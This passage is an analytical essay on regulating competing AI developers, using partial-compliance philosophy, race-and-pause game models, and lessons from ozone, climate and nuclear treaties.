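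A second charge is that an attractive destination makes people careless about how they reach it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this in two essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The essays present AGI as the next stage of history, so that anyone who opposes it seems to be resisting moral progress. One of them, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the basic development of AI as seemingly inevitable. But Amodei also calls it dangerous "to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world", and says he gives details because a concrete vision advances discussion more than an abstract one.

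Defenders of ideals answer that people can treat a vision as a revisable guess. That is harder for a company whose investors have paid for the vision than for a philosopher. But giving up ideals would not remove the danger, because frightening visions can have the same effect. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories of salvation and of apocalypse both make AGI look urgent and unavoidable, and help to justify leaving control of it to a few people. Who writes the vision and whether anyone else can change it matter more than whether it is hopeful or frightening.

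Tristan Katz, another of MacAskill's commenters, worries that hopeful visions may mislead people even when the author is careful. He compares them to describing a good nuclear future before anyone had built a bomb, without adding that it would be best to wait until the technology was safe. Jonas Hallgren replied that people find it easier to act on a positive picture than on a prohibition, particularly if nobody can stop the technology. An author can easily heed Katz's warning by describing a good future and recommending delay in the same essay.

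Ideals can be useful even if nobody can predict how AI will develop, because some practical choices depend on the end state a government wants. A government that wants machines to take over only dull jobs should fund tools that assist workers, while one that hopes to end paid work will need something like a universal income. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) opposes "speculative dogmatism" and calls for pragmatic regulation. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues for a middle course, a pragmatic utopianism that combines hope with humility, because avoiding apocalypse is not enough.

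### Three versions of a rule

The regulator has to turn one of these approaches into a rule for the two developers.

| Approach | What the rule would require today | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Full ideal | No release until independent testers put the yearly accident risk below one in a million | Only if the regulator revises its ideal |
| Next improvement | Test results thirty days before release | Whenever the regulator finds a better rule |
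| Intermediate state | The same notice, and approval for any version that the developer could not recall | After three years, unless the legislature renews it |

Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, asked when the second and third approaches would recommend different actions. They might differ over recalls. Suppose a developer can sell either of two versions for ten years. The first would injure 10 people a year, and nobody could recall it. The second would injure 12, but the developer could recall and repair it. Each has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would appear after a year and then injure 20 more people annually. A regulator that looked only at the next year would choose the first version. Over ten years, the first can be expected to injure 100 + 0.2 × 20 × 9 = 136 people, and the second 120 if the developer repairs any defect as soon as it appears.

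A piecemeal reformer who looked ten years ahead would make the same choice, so in this example the two approaches differ only in their time horizon. But if nobody can estimate the chance of a defect, the reformer cannot calculate whether recalls are worthwhile, while a regulator aiming for an intermediate state still has a reason to insist on them. That regulator also has a reason to bind both developers, because if the careless one released a single version that nobody could recall, everyone would lose the option of a recall.

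## What a developer should do when its rivals do not comply

A regulator can't always bind both developers. The careless one may be in another country, or the legislature may not have passed the rule yet. The careful developer then has to decide how much to do by itself. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* surveys the philosophical work on such problems.

### Fair shares and slack

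A person's fair share is what they would have to do if everyone else did their part. When others don't, people can do their fair share anyway, do more, or do less. Valentini takes these three options from the political philosopher David Miller and gives a case for each. Sandra, the rich woman, should probably do more, and Jason, the lone protester, may do less. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week, which is his fair share. He probably doesn't have to campaign for ten, because the cause needs more campaigners rather than more work from the same ones.

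The cases differ in how far the effect of one person's contribution depends on what other people do. Sandra's money helps someone whether or not anyone else gives, while Jason's protest achieves nothing without a crowd. The careful developer has duties of each kind. Testing its own products prevents injuries whatever its rival does, so it has reason to do at least its full share. Campaigning for a rule that binds both companies is more like Hugh's work. Pausing alone may be worse than protesting alone, because Jason's protest would hurt only Jason, whereas a lone pause raised the total risk of disaster in the regulator's invented estimates.

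The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks the moral demands on people who comply should not exceed what they would be if everyone complied, according to a review of his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*. The effect of this limit on a company depends on how the demand is measured. Suppose a six-month test costs $10 million in laboratory time, and a careful developer also loses $40 million in sales if its rival doesn't test. The test takes six months whether or not the rival complies, so a limit on time would not shorten it. But the rival's noncompliance raises the developer's total cost from $10 million to $50 million. If the limit applies to money, the developer could stop testing once its total costs reach $10 million.

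Murphy's limit concerns duties to help other people. The duty to test a dangerous product is closer to a duty not to injure them, and few people think such a duty shrinks because a competitor ignores it. A haulage company can't defend its bald tyres by pointing out that its rivals save money the same way. The careful developer can therefore cite Murphy's limit to refuse extra work, such as paying for tests of its rival's products, but not to skip its own tests.

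In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013) also denies that justice requires compliers to do the shirkers' share as well, but for a different reason. He discusses agreements such as fishing quotas, where each country has a fair target and some ignore it. The countries that shirk could have complied, and he thinks they remain responsible for what they left undone.

Other philosophers reply that the shirkers can remain responsible even though someone else has to act. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) imagines two children drowning in a pond near two people, each of whom could easily save one. One person does nothing, and the other barely manages to save both children. The idle person has wronged a child, and has also wronged the rescuer by dumping a burden on them. Finley distinguishes between expecting people to do what they owe and expecting them to do what they probably will.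 The rescuer should plan around what the other person will probably do, but we should still blame that person for failing to do what they owed.

This seems right for the pond, and it gives the careful developer a sensible policy. It should plan as if its rival won't test, and still demand that the rival test or pay compensation. Whether a government may force the careful developer to do more than its share is a separate question. In a debate about refugees, Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* defends the view that others may sometimes enforce a state's duty to take up slack, against the view that states have only a humanitarian obligation to do more.

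Extra demands can also backfire. Brandstedt (2017), in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice*, warns that people who have to carry other people's burdens may give up their own, like a child who quits a shared chore after his brother abandons it. If a regulator responded to the careless developer by requiring twelve months of testing from the careful one, the careful developer might drop even the six months it was already doing.

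### Six responses to noncompliance

*The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney, 2016) lists six responses to noncompliance, including taking up the slack. If some countries don't cut their emissions as they should, someone will get less than they are owed or do more than they should have to. The responses are ways to reduce that shortfall or distribute it. The table gives climate examples and applies the six responses to the two developers.

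| Response | In climate policy | For the two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Accept more warming than governments agreed in Paris | Accept a yearly accident risk of ten in a million instead of one |
| Reallocate the duty | Complying countries cut their emissions further | The careful developer pays to test its rival's products |
| Let costs fall on third parties | Build a dam that displaces local people | Ban a component that harmless small firms also need |
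| Let victims put costs on noncompliers | A poor farmer takes low-carbon technology without permission | Neighbours blockade the careless developer's plant |
| Compromise other ideals | Flood a valley of great natural value | Keep safety research secret so that the rival can't misuse it |
| Change the incentives | Subsidise clean technology | Fine developers more than they gain by rushing |

Caney argues that no single response is right for everybody. It would be absurd to ask a Bangladeshi villager to cut emissions further because Americans won't, but a wealthy American might have to. Similarly, a government can fine a careless developer, while a careful developer can only campaign for the fine and share its evidence. Changing the incentives looks best where it is possible, because it can get the noncomplier to comply, whereas lowering the target does not change its conduct.

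Caney thinks people need a moral theory to choose among the six responses, but they don't need to derive the answer from an account of a perfect society. They have to weigh a climate policy's effects on health, food and land together. A developer's decision has similarly wide effects. If a pause delays a useful medicine, some of the harm falls on the people who needed it.

### How far others may go against a noncomplier

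Some of Caney's responses allow people to treat a noncomplier in ways that would normally be wrong. An ideal can help them judge how far they may go. The regulator asks what duties each company would have if both complied. The careless developer would have a duty to test for six months, so it cannot fairly complain about a measure that makes it do so or that takes away the profit from not testing.

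The company has a better complaint about a fine larger than what it gained by breaking the rule. In the earlier example, the fine had to exceed the gains from cheating by about $4 million because inspectors wouldn't always catch it. The justification for the extra money is that the company could have avoided the fine by obeying the rule. That doesn't apply to a company that broke the rule by accident or had no laboratory to run the test.

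The redundancy objection is weaker here than it was against benchmarks and targets. The regulator needs to know each company's fair share, though not to have a complete picture of a safe industry, and it can find that share only by asking what would happen if everyone complied.

Weighing the harm of a response against the harm it would prevent matters most when the response is violent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) notes that some writers have suggested the United States and China could enforce an agreement on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such an attack could kill technicians and cut off computing services to hospitals that had broken no agreement, and an attacker who misread the evidence might strike a country that was complying. Rawls defended his firearms law by arguing that the armed sects threatened liberty more than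 the law did. Anyone who proposes sabotage has to make the same case for a much more harmful measure, and show that milder penalties won't work.

The careful developer can retaliate most easily by racing too. This reduces the careless developer's advantage, but it also exposes the public to a second reckless company, which in Caney's terms shifts the burden onto third parties. A threat to race is therefore much easier to defend if it prevents a race than if the company has to carry it out.

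### When a promise to pace can work

Developers can pace their work, which means limiting how fast their technology advances so that safety work can keep up. The invented numbers below show what each company gets from its choice, including profits and its own exposure to disaster.

| | Careless developer paces | Careless developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer paces** | 4 each | Careful 0, careless 5 |
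| **Careful developer races** | Careful 5, careless 0 | 1 each |

Each of the two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Game theorists call this collective-action problem a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the careful developer promises to pace only while it can verify that its rival is pacing. If the careless developer races, inspectors detect it with probability q. The careful developer then races too, and the careless one gets 1 instead of 5. On average, racing is worth 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q to the careless developer. Pacing is worth 4, so it does better by pacing when q is greater than 1/4.

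The required chance of detection, one in four, is low, but the calculation assumes that inspectors detect racing in time for the careful developer to respond. If the gains from racing build up evenly and the careful developer responds after a fraction d of the race, the careless one gets 5d + (1 − d) = 1 + 4d. Racing is then a mistake if d is below 3/4. But if a head start of a few weeks settles the race, detection a month later won't deter racing, even if it is certain.

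False alarms raise the detection probability, q, needed to deter racing. If inspectors wrongly report a pacing company 20 per cent of the time, and both companies then race, pacing is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and q has to exceed 0.4. The careful developer must accept inspection too, because it would also gain by racing in secret.

The game changes if the lone racer gets 3 instead of 5 because it is likely to cause a disaster that ruins it as well. If the rival paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Pacing is then best when p is greater than 1/2, even without a penalty. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. They reason that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and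 of losing control of the system, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate.

Much of the dispute about racing is about whether the lone racer's payoff is closer to 5 or to 3. Two company heads have spoken as if it were 3. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both. The remarks are weak evidence, since a company head can say he would stop if everyone else did without having to do anything.

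Voluntary promises may also help a regulator decide which developers to punish. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes models of many developers in which more profitable strategies spread. Under some conditions, unsafe conduct spreads even though safe conduct would be better for everyone. Punishing all unsafe conduct reduced it under those conditions but also suppressed innovation in cases where the risks were worth taking. Punishing only developers who had broken a promise to be safe avoided most of that loss.

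### Whether rivals should know more about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which suggests that some information is dangerous. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

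Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team wins one time in n and then runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

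The table gives the formulas' results when teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and capability matters fairly strongly (μ = 2).

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, more teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and halving it cuts the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent.

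This result does not show that inspection is harmful in general, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, as a conditional promise requires. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can watch each other and stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm would rather stop second, and faster detection makes it more attractive to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an agreement that much faster detection would restore.

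In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose profits would grow by 5 per cent a year if both firms raced, and by 3 per cent if both paced themselves to match safety research. Their formula implies that the firms earn more by pacing together if racing carries an average risk of disaster above 2 per cent a year. But at intermediate levels of risk, either pacing or racing can persist once both firms are doing it, so they may still end up racing. They are also more likely to race if they can hide new capabilities for a while. In the model, a disaster matters only because it ends the firms' profits, so firms that cared about other people's losses would have more reason to pace.

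An inspector could report whether a company has kept to the agreed pace, which is helpful for rivals to know, without reporting how close it is to a breakthrough, which is harmful for them to know. Some of the harmful information would still get out, because a company that knows its rival's pace can guess a good deal about its progress.

### Four situations for two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They wrote the preprint at KU Leuven and other institutions, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

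Two states each choose to race or pause. Each gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, so W measures the winner's advantage and C the harm from losing control. The winner causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. The model's other two quantities are the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

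If two evenly matched states both pause, with W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, it wins 82 per cent of the time and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so a state that trusts its rival to pause will also pause if it thinks losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause whatever its rival does only if C is above about 8.9. The table also shows what happens when one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

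| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race |
| 3 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") |
| 5 | Trust | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

When the cost of catastrophe is 3, the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33. In his column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha points out that, in this model, the laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right, and a wider gap makes the laggard slightly more willing to race. But the wider gap also reduces the danger. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 90 per cent to 99, the chance that a laggard racing alone causes a catastrophe falls from 5 per cent to less than 1.

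A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes a pause easier. If W is 0.5, evenly matched states that trust each other will pause once C exceeds 0.3 instead of 1.6. Sinha notes that US President Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies the highest possible winner's advantage.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing public polls, open letters and new AI safety institutes. But the model depends on what governments believe, and Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" in September 2026. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. In the model, a state that pauses can still win superintelligence safely, so the results support slower and safer development better than a permanent ban. The states also choose only once, although real governments could renew or abandon a pause every year.

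*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a disaster hurts winner and loser alike, so the harm cancels out when each player compares racing with stopping. Players then race however bad the disaster would be. If a rival will build the same machine with the same chance of disaster, stopping doesn't make anyone safer. In the KU Leuven model, the harm doesn't cancel out, because a state that pauses sometimes wins and prevents the catastrophe. The two models therefore differ in how much one side's restraint lowers the total risk.

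### Absolute and marginal risk

Developers measure that effect in two ways. Absolute risk is all the risk that a developer's systems pose, while marginal risk is what they add to the risk that others already pose. In the regulator's invented estimates, the careful developer's absolute risk is 3 per cent, but its marginal risk is minus 4 percentage points, because total risk is 10 per cent if it continues and 14 per cent if it pauses alone.

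Marginal risk is the right figure for a developer deciding what will make people safer today, but a poor guide to who is responsible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the most advanced technology. If two firms are equally advanced, either can truthfully say that the danger would be just as great without it, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though together they cause all of the risk.

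Finley discusses the same excuse. Six children are drowning, and three swimmers can each save two easily or three with difficulty. One swimmer saves three, while the other two, Smith and Jones, do nothing. Jones says he put no burden on the rescuer, who would have had to save three even if Jones had helped, and Smith says the same. Finley borrows an answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on voting. Everyone who votes for the winner helps to elect them, even if they win by thousands, and Smith and Jones both contributed to the rescuer's burden in the same way. The argument shows that each of the two level firms shares the blame for the danger, but not that either would reduce the danger by leaving.

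A marginal standard can also let total risk rise over time. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. Two developers taking turns could raise the risk from 10 to 20 per cent in ten releases, all of them permitted. A limit on total risk would have stopped them. The same problem threatens any competitor-contingent commitment, a promise whose force depends on what rival developers do, such as those in Anthropic's safety policy. If each company may relax its standard to match the others, one careless company can lead them all to lower their standards.

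### "If we stop, someone worse leads"

Developers often defend racing by saying that a worse company would lead if they stopped. This argument justifies racing only if a rival could take the lead and would be more dangerous there than they are. Staying in the race must also prevent more harm than it causes, and there must be no better option.

Whether a rival would take the lead during a pause depends on how far behind it is. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up, so it slows down without falling behind. A company with a two-year lead therefore can't reject a six-month pause on the grounds that a rival would overtake it, provided it can see its rival's progress. If rivals can hide what they have built, the leader has to keep a margin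 in case they are further along than they appear.

The claim that the rival is worse is harder to test, because every developer can make it about every other. If two developers each say the other is more dangerous, at most one is right. Outsiders could compare their accident records, test results and cancelled releases. In the KU Leuven model, both racers carry the same 15 per cent risk, so replacing one leader with another doesn't change how safe the winner is. The belief can also help cause the race it predicts. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, neither stops, and disaster is certain.

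In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its advocates overestimate what the winner gains. A careful developer therefore has to subtract the danger it provokes by racing from the danger it prevents. If its lead prevents four points of risk, but its speed frightens a careless developer into adding five, it should slow down. Nobody can measure either figure well. A company that profits from racing is likely to overestimate the danger it prevents and underestimate the danger it provokes, so someone else should check its estimates.

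A developer has options between stopping and racing. Even if the rival is close, reckless and impossible to provoke further, the argument supports going only as fast as the developer must to keep a lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend most of that year on tests. It can also publish the conditions under which it would pace, and offer to be the first to let inspectors into its buildings.

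## Treaties that pair a long-term goal with revisable steps

Governments that share a hazard have no regulator above them, and each is bound only by what it agrees to. Since the 1980s, they have often responded by writing a long-term goal and interim targets into the same agreement, with a procedure for revising the interim targets.

The goal sets a direction and lets governments measure how far they fall short, while the steps are requirements they can meet. Suppose the only rule for the two developers is that each must halve its accident risk within a year, and both do. The regulator can announce full compliance, but if the one-in-a-million limit is also on record, the regulator must add how far each company still has to go. The limit alone would work no better, because a company that had halved its risk would be in breach just like one that had done nothing.

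Pairing a long-term goal with revisable steps also makes bargaining easier, because governments that disagree about how fast to act can often agree on where they want to end up. Both cautious and ambitious governments can accept a small step, the cautious ones because they aren't promising a larger one and the ambitious ones because they can cite the goal when they ask for more. But they may sign the same treaty with opposite expectations about whether larger steps will follow.

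### The devices

Governments can begin with a framework convention, which commits them to cooperate and share research, and add protocols with numerical limits later. They signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. A framework requires little of the governments that join, and it gives them a secretariat and regular meetings before they have to negotiate limits. Because it requires so little, they may also be content never to add limits.

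Scheduled reviews put any shortfall against the long-term goal on the agenda, even if no one in power wants to discuss it. A rule against backsliding lets governments tighten their targets but not loosen them, although a government that is free to leave the treaty can avoid the rule by withdrawing.

An entry-into-force threshold delays a treaty's obligations until enough countries have ratified it, so that no country has to act alone. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications by countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases it controlled in 1986, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. If the threshold is too high, any country that refuses to ratify can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still hasn't done so thirty years later.

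Trade measures against outsiders reduce what a country gains by staying out of a treaty, and payments to poorer members reduce what those countries lose by joining. Rawls's distinction between those who cannot comply and those who will not helps in choosing between these measures, since a trade ban would only impoverish a country that cannot afford to replace its equipment.

| Device | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear disarmament |
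|---|---|---|---|
| Framework first | Vienna Convention, 1985 | UN climate convention, 1992 | None |
| Scheduled review | At least every four years from 1990 | Every five years from 2023 | Every five years, by consensus |
| No backsliding | Cuts deepen on fixed dates | Each pledge must go beyond the last | None |
| Entry threshold | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | 55 countries with 55 per cent of emissions | 44 named countries, for the test ban |
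| Trade measures | Ban on trade with outsiders | None | None |
| Payments | A fund since 1990 | Climate finance, often disputed | None |

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Sunlight breaks them down high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The governments that met in Montreal in 1987 said their ultimate objective was to eliminate such emissions, but they agreed only to partial cuts. Richer countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so their concentration would have kept rising even if emissions had halved.

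The parties tightened these limits twice in five years.

| Meeting | CFC limits for richer countries, against 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20 per cent cut in 1993, 50 per cent cut in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut in 1995, 85 per cent cut in 1997, phase-out in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut in 1994, phase-out in 1996 |

The Protocol made this unusually easy. To control a new gas, the parties have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To deepen the cuts for a gas already on the list, they can vote by a large majority, and the result binds every party, including those that voted against it. In 1987 one article held all the controls. The current text has ten more, Articles 2A to 2J, each for a different group of gases, as the article list in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows.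 (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

Members also had to stop buying the gases from countries outside the treaty, and they extended this ban as they added gases. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), for example, applied it to the pesticide methyl bromide. An outside country was exempt if it showed that it was meeting the limits, so the ban penalized pollution rather than the refusal to sign.

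Developing countries that used little of the gases had ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until the London meeting created a fund to pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The producers changed sides during these negotiations. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had slowed its search for substitutes around 1980, when it expected no regulation and therefore no customers for a more expensive product. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Many firms could make CFCs cheaply, but only a few had the laboratories to develop replacements. A ban on CFCs therefore gave those few firms a market that competition had prevented. The 1987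 cuts were a mild case of technology-forcing, since they created demand for replacements that were not yet on sale.

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization says it expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

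Measurements in any single year are a poor guide to this progress. The Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its 2025 peak, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). A year later the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. Its partners at NASA estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been as concentrated as they were in 2000. Governments that judged the treaty by the size of the hole would have concluded that it was working in 2025 and failing in 2026, although its members had done much the same in both years.

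Counting production has gaps too, because it relies on what governments report. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

The replacements for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties already had a treaty they could extend, so in Kigali in 2016 they agreed to cut HFCs as well, by 80 per cent by 2047. KT Press reports that this could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

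In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from the $965 million they had provided for the previous three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that only $360 million of the new total is new money. It also reports that the treaty's expert panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the agreed sum is little more than half of the lower figure.

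### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 with a goal of holding global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government decides how much to cut its emissions. It must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, and each pledge should go beyond the last. The agreement sets no penalty for missing a pledge. A committee can examine the case, but its rules forbid it to punish anyone.

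The third round of pledges, covering the years to 2035, was due in February 2025. Only 60 parties had submitted theirs by the end of that September, according to Global Issues' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). By 18 November 2026, 167 had done so, according to the draft decision in the UN climate secretariat's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (UNFCCC, 2026).

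UNEP compares the pledges with the goal every year. Its October 2026 estimate measures cuts against 2025 global emissions, which were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

| Cut from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Under full implementation of the new pledges | 5–8 per cent | 11–15 per cent |
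| To keep warming below 2°C | 11 per cent | 24 per cent |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 18 per cent | 45 per cent |

Even if governments kept every pledge, including those that depend on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and the pledges to 2.6°C, and that warming would still reach 2.1°C in the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their net-zero targets.

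The gap of 16 billion tonnes would have been 25 billion if measured against the path UNEP used a year earlier. UNEP replaced that path, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, because nobody could follow it any longer. On the new path, temperatures peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before coming down, with about an even chance of reaching 1.5°C by 2100. The gap is about a third smaller because UNEP accepted a higher peak, not because governments made progress. The new path is no easier to follow, since it requires cuts of 5.7 per cent a year from 2025, while the old one required 5 per cent a year from 2019.

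A second gap, between pledges and policies, seemed to shrink in 2026. Mail & Guardian explains that this was largely because the United States left the agreement, so UNEP counted its current policies instead of its pledge. By this measure, the gap can shrink because a country abandons its pledge.

UNEP could not have detected either distortion without a fixed temperature goal to compare against, which strongly supports having one. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since. Without the goal, governments could have called this a success. The goal also gives citizens an argument to use in their own courts, because the International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that a government's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to it.

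The case that the steps have helped rests on projections. According to the UN draft, some forecasts before Paris were for more than 4°C of warming, and full implementation of the current pledges would bring about 2.6°C. But forecasters have also changed their methods since 2015, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimists expected, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without the agreement. Projected warming under the pledges has also risen since 2025, when UNEP put it at 2.3–2.5°C.

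Governments failed to adopt the draft at the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026. The European Union and others insisted that it repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union's threat to walk out and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The temperature goal and the pledges remain in place, but they are hard to strengthen at any summit that requires consensus.

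### Nuclear disarmament

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire them and admits inspectors to check. In return, Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline, warhead limit or penalty.

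The nuclear powers have mostly favoured a step-by-step approach. They would first end nuclear tests, then stop producing the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and then gradually reduce their arsenals to zero. At the 2000 review conference, all the members agreed on thirteen such steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 the members adopted a 64-point action plan.

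The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts, through treaties with each other and after the Cold War ended, when both had far more weapons than they wanted. The steps that countries agreed to take together have made much less progress. The nuclear test ban is not in force, and negotiators have never begun serious work on the ban on bomb material, which they agreed to pursue in 1995. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

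In 2017 countries without nuclear weapons, tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. At the UN, 122 countries voted for it and only the Netherlands voted against, while the nuclear powers and most of their allies stayed away. Its supporters argued that the step-by-step approach had replaced the goal it was supposed to serve, because each step depended on better relations between the great powers, and the nuclear powers decided when relations were good enough. The ban took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy members.

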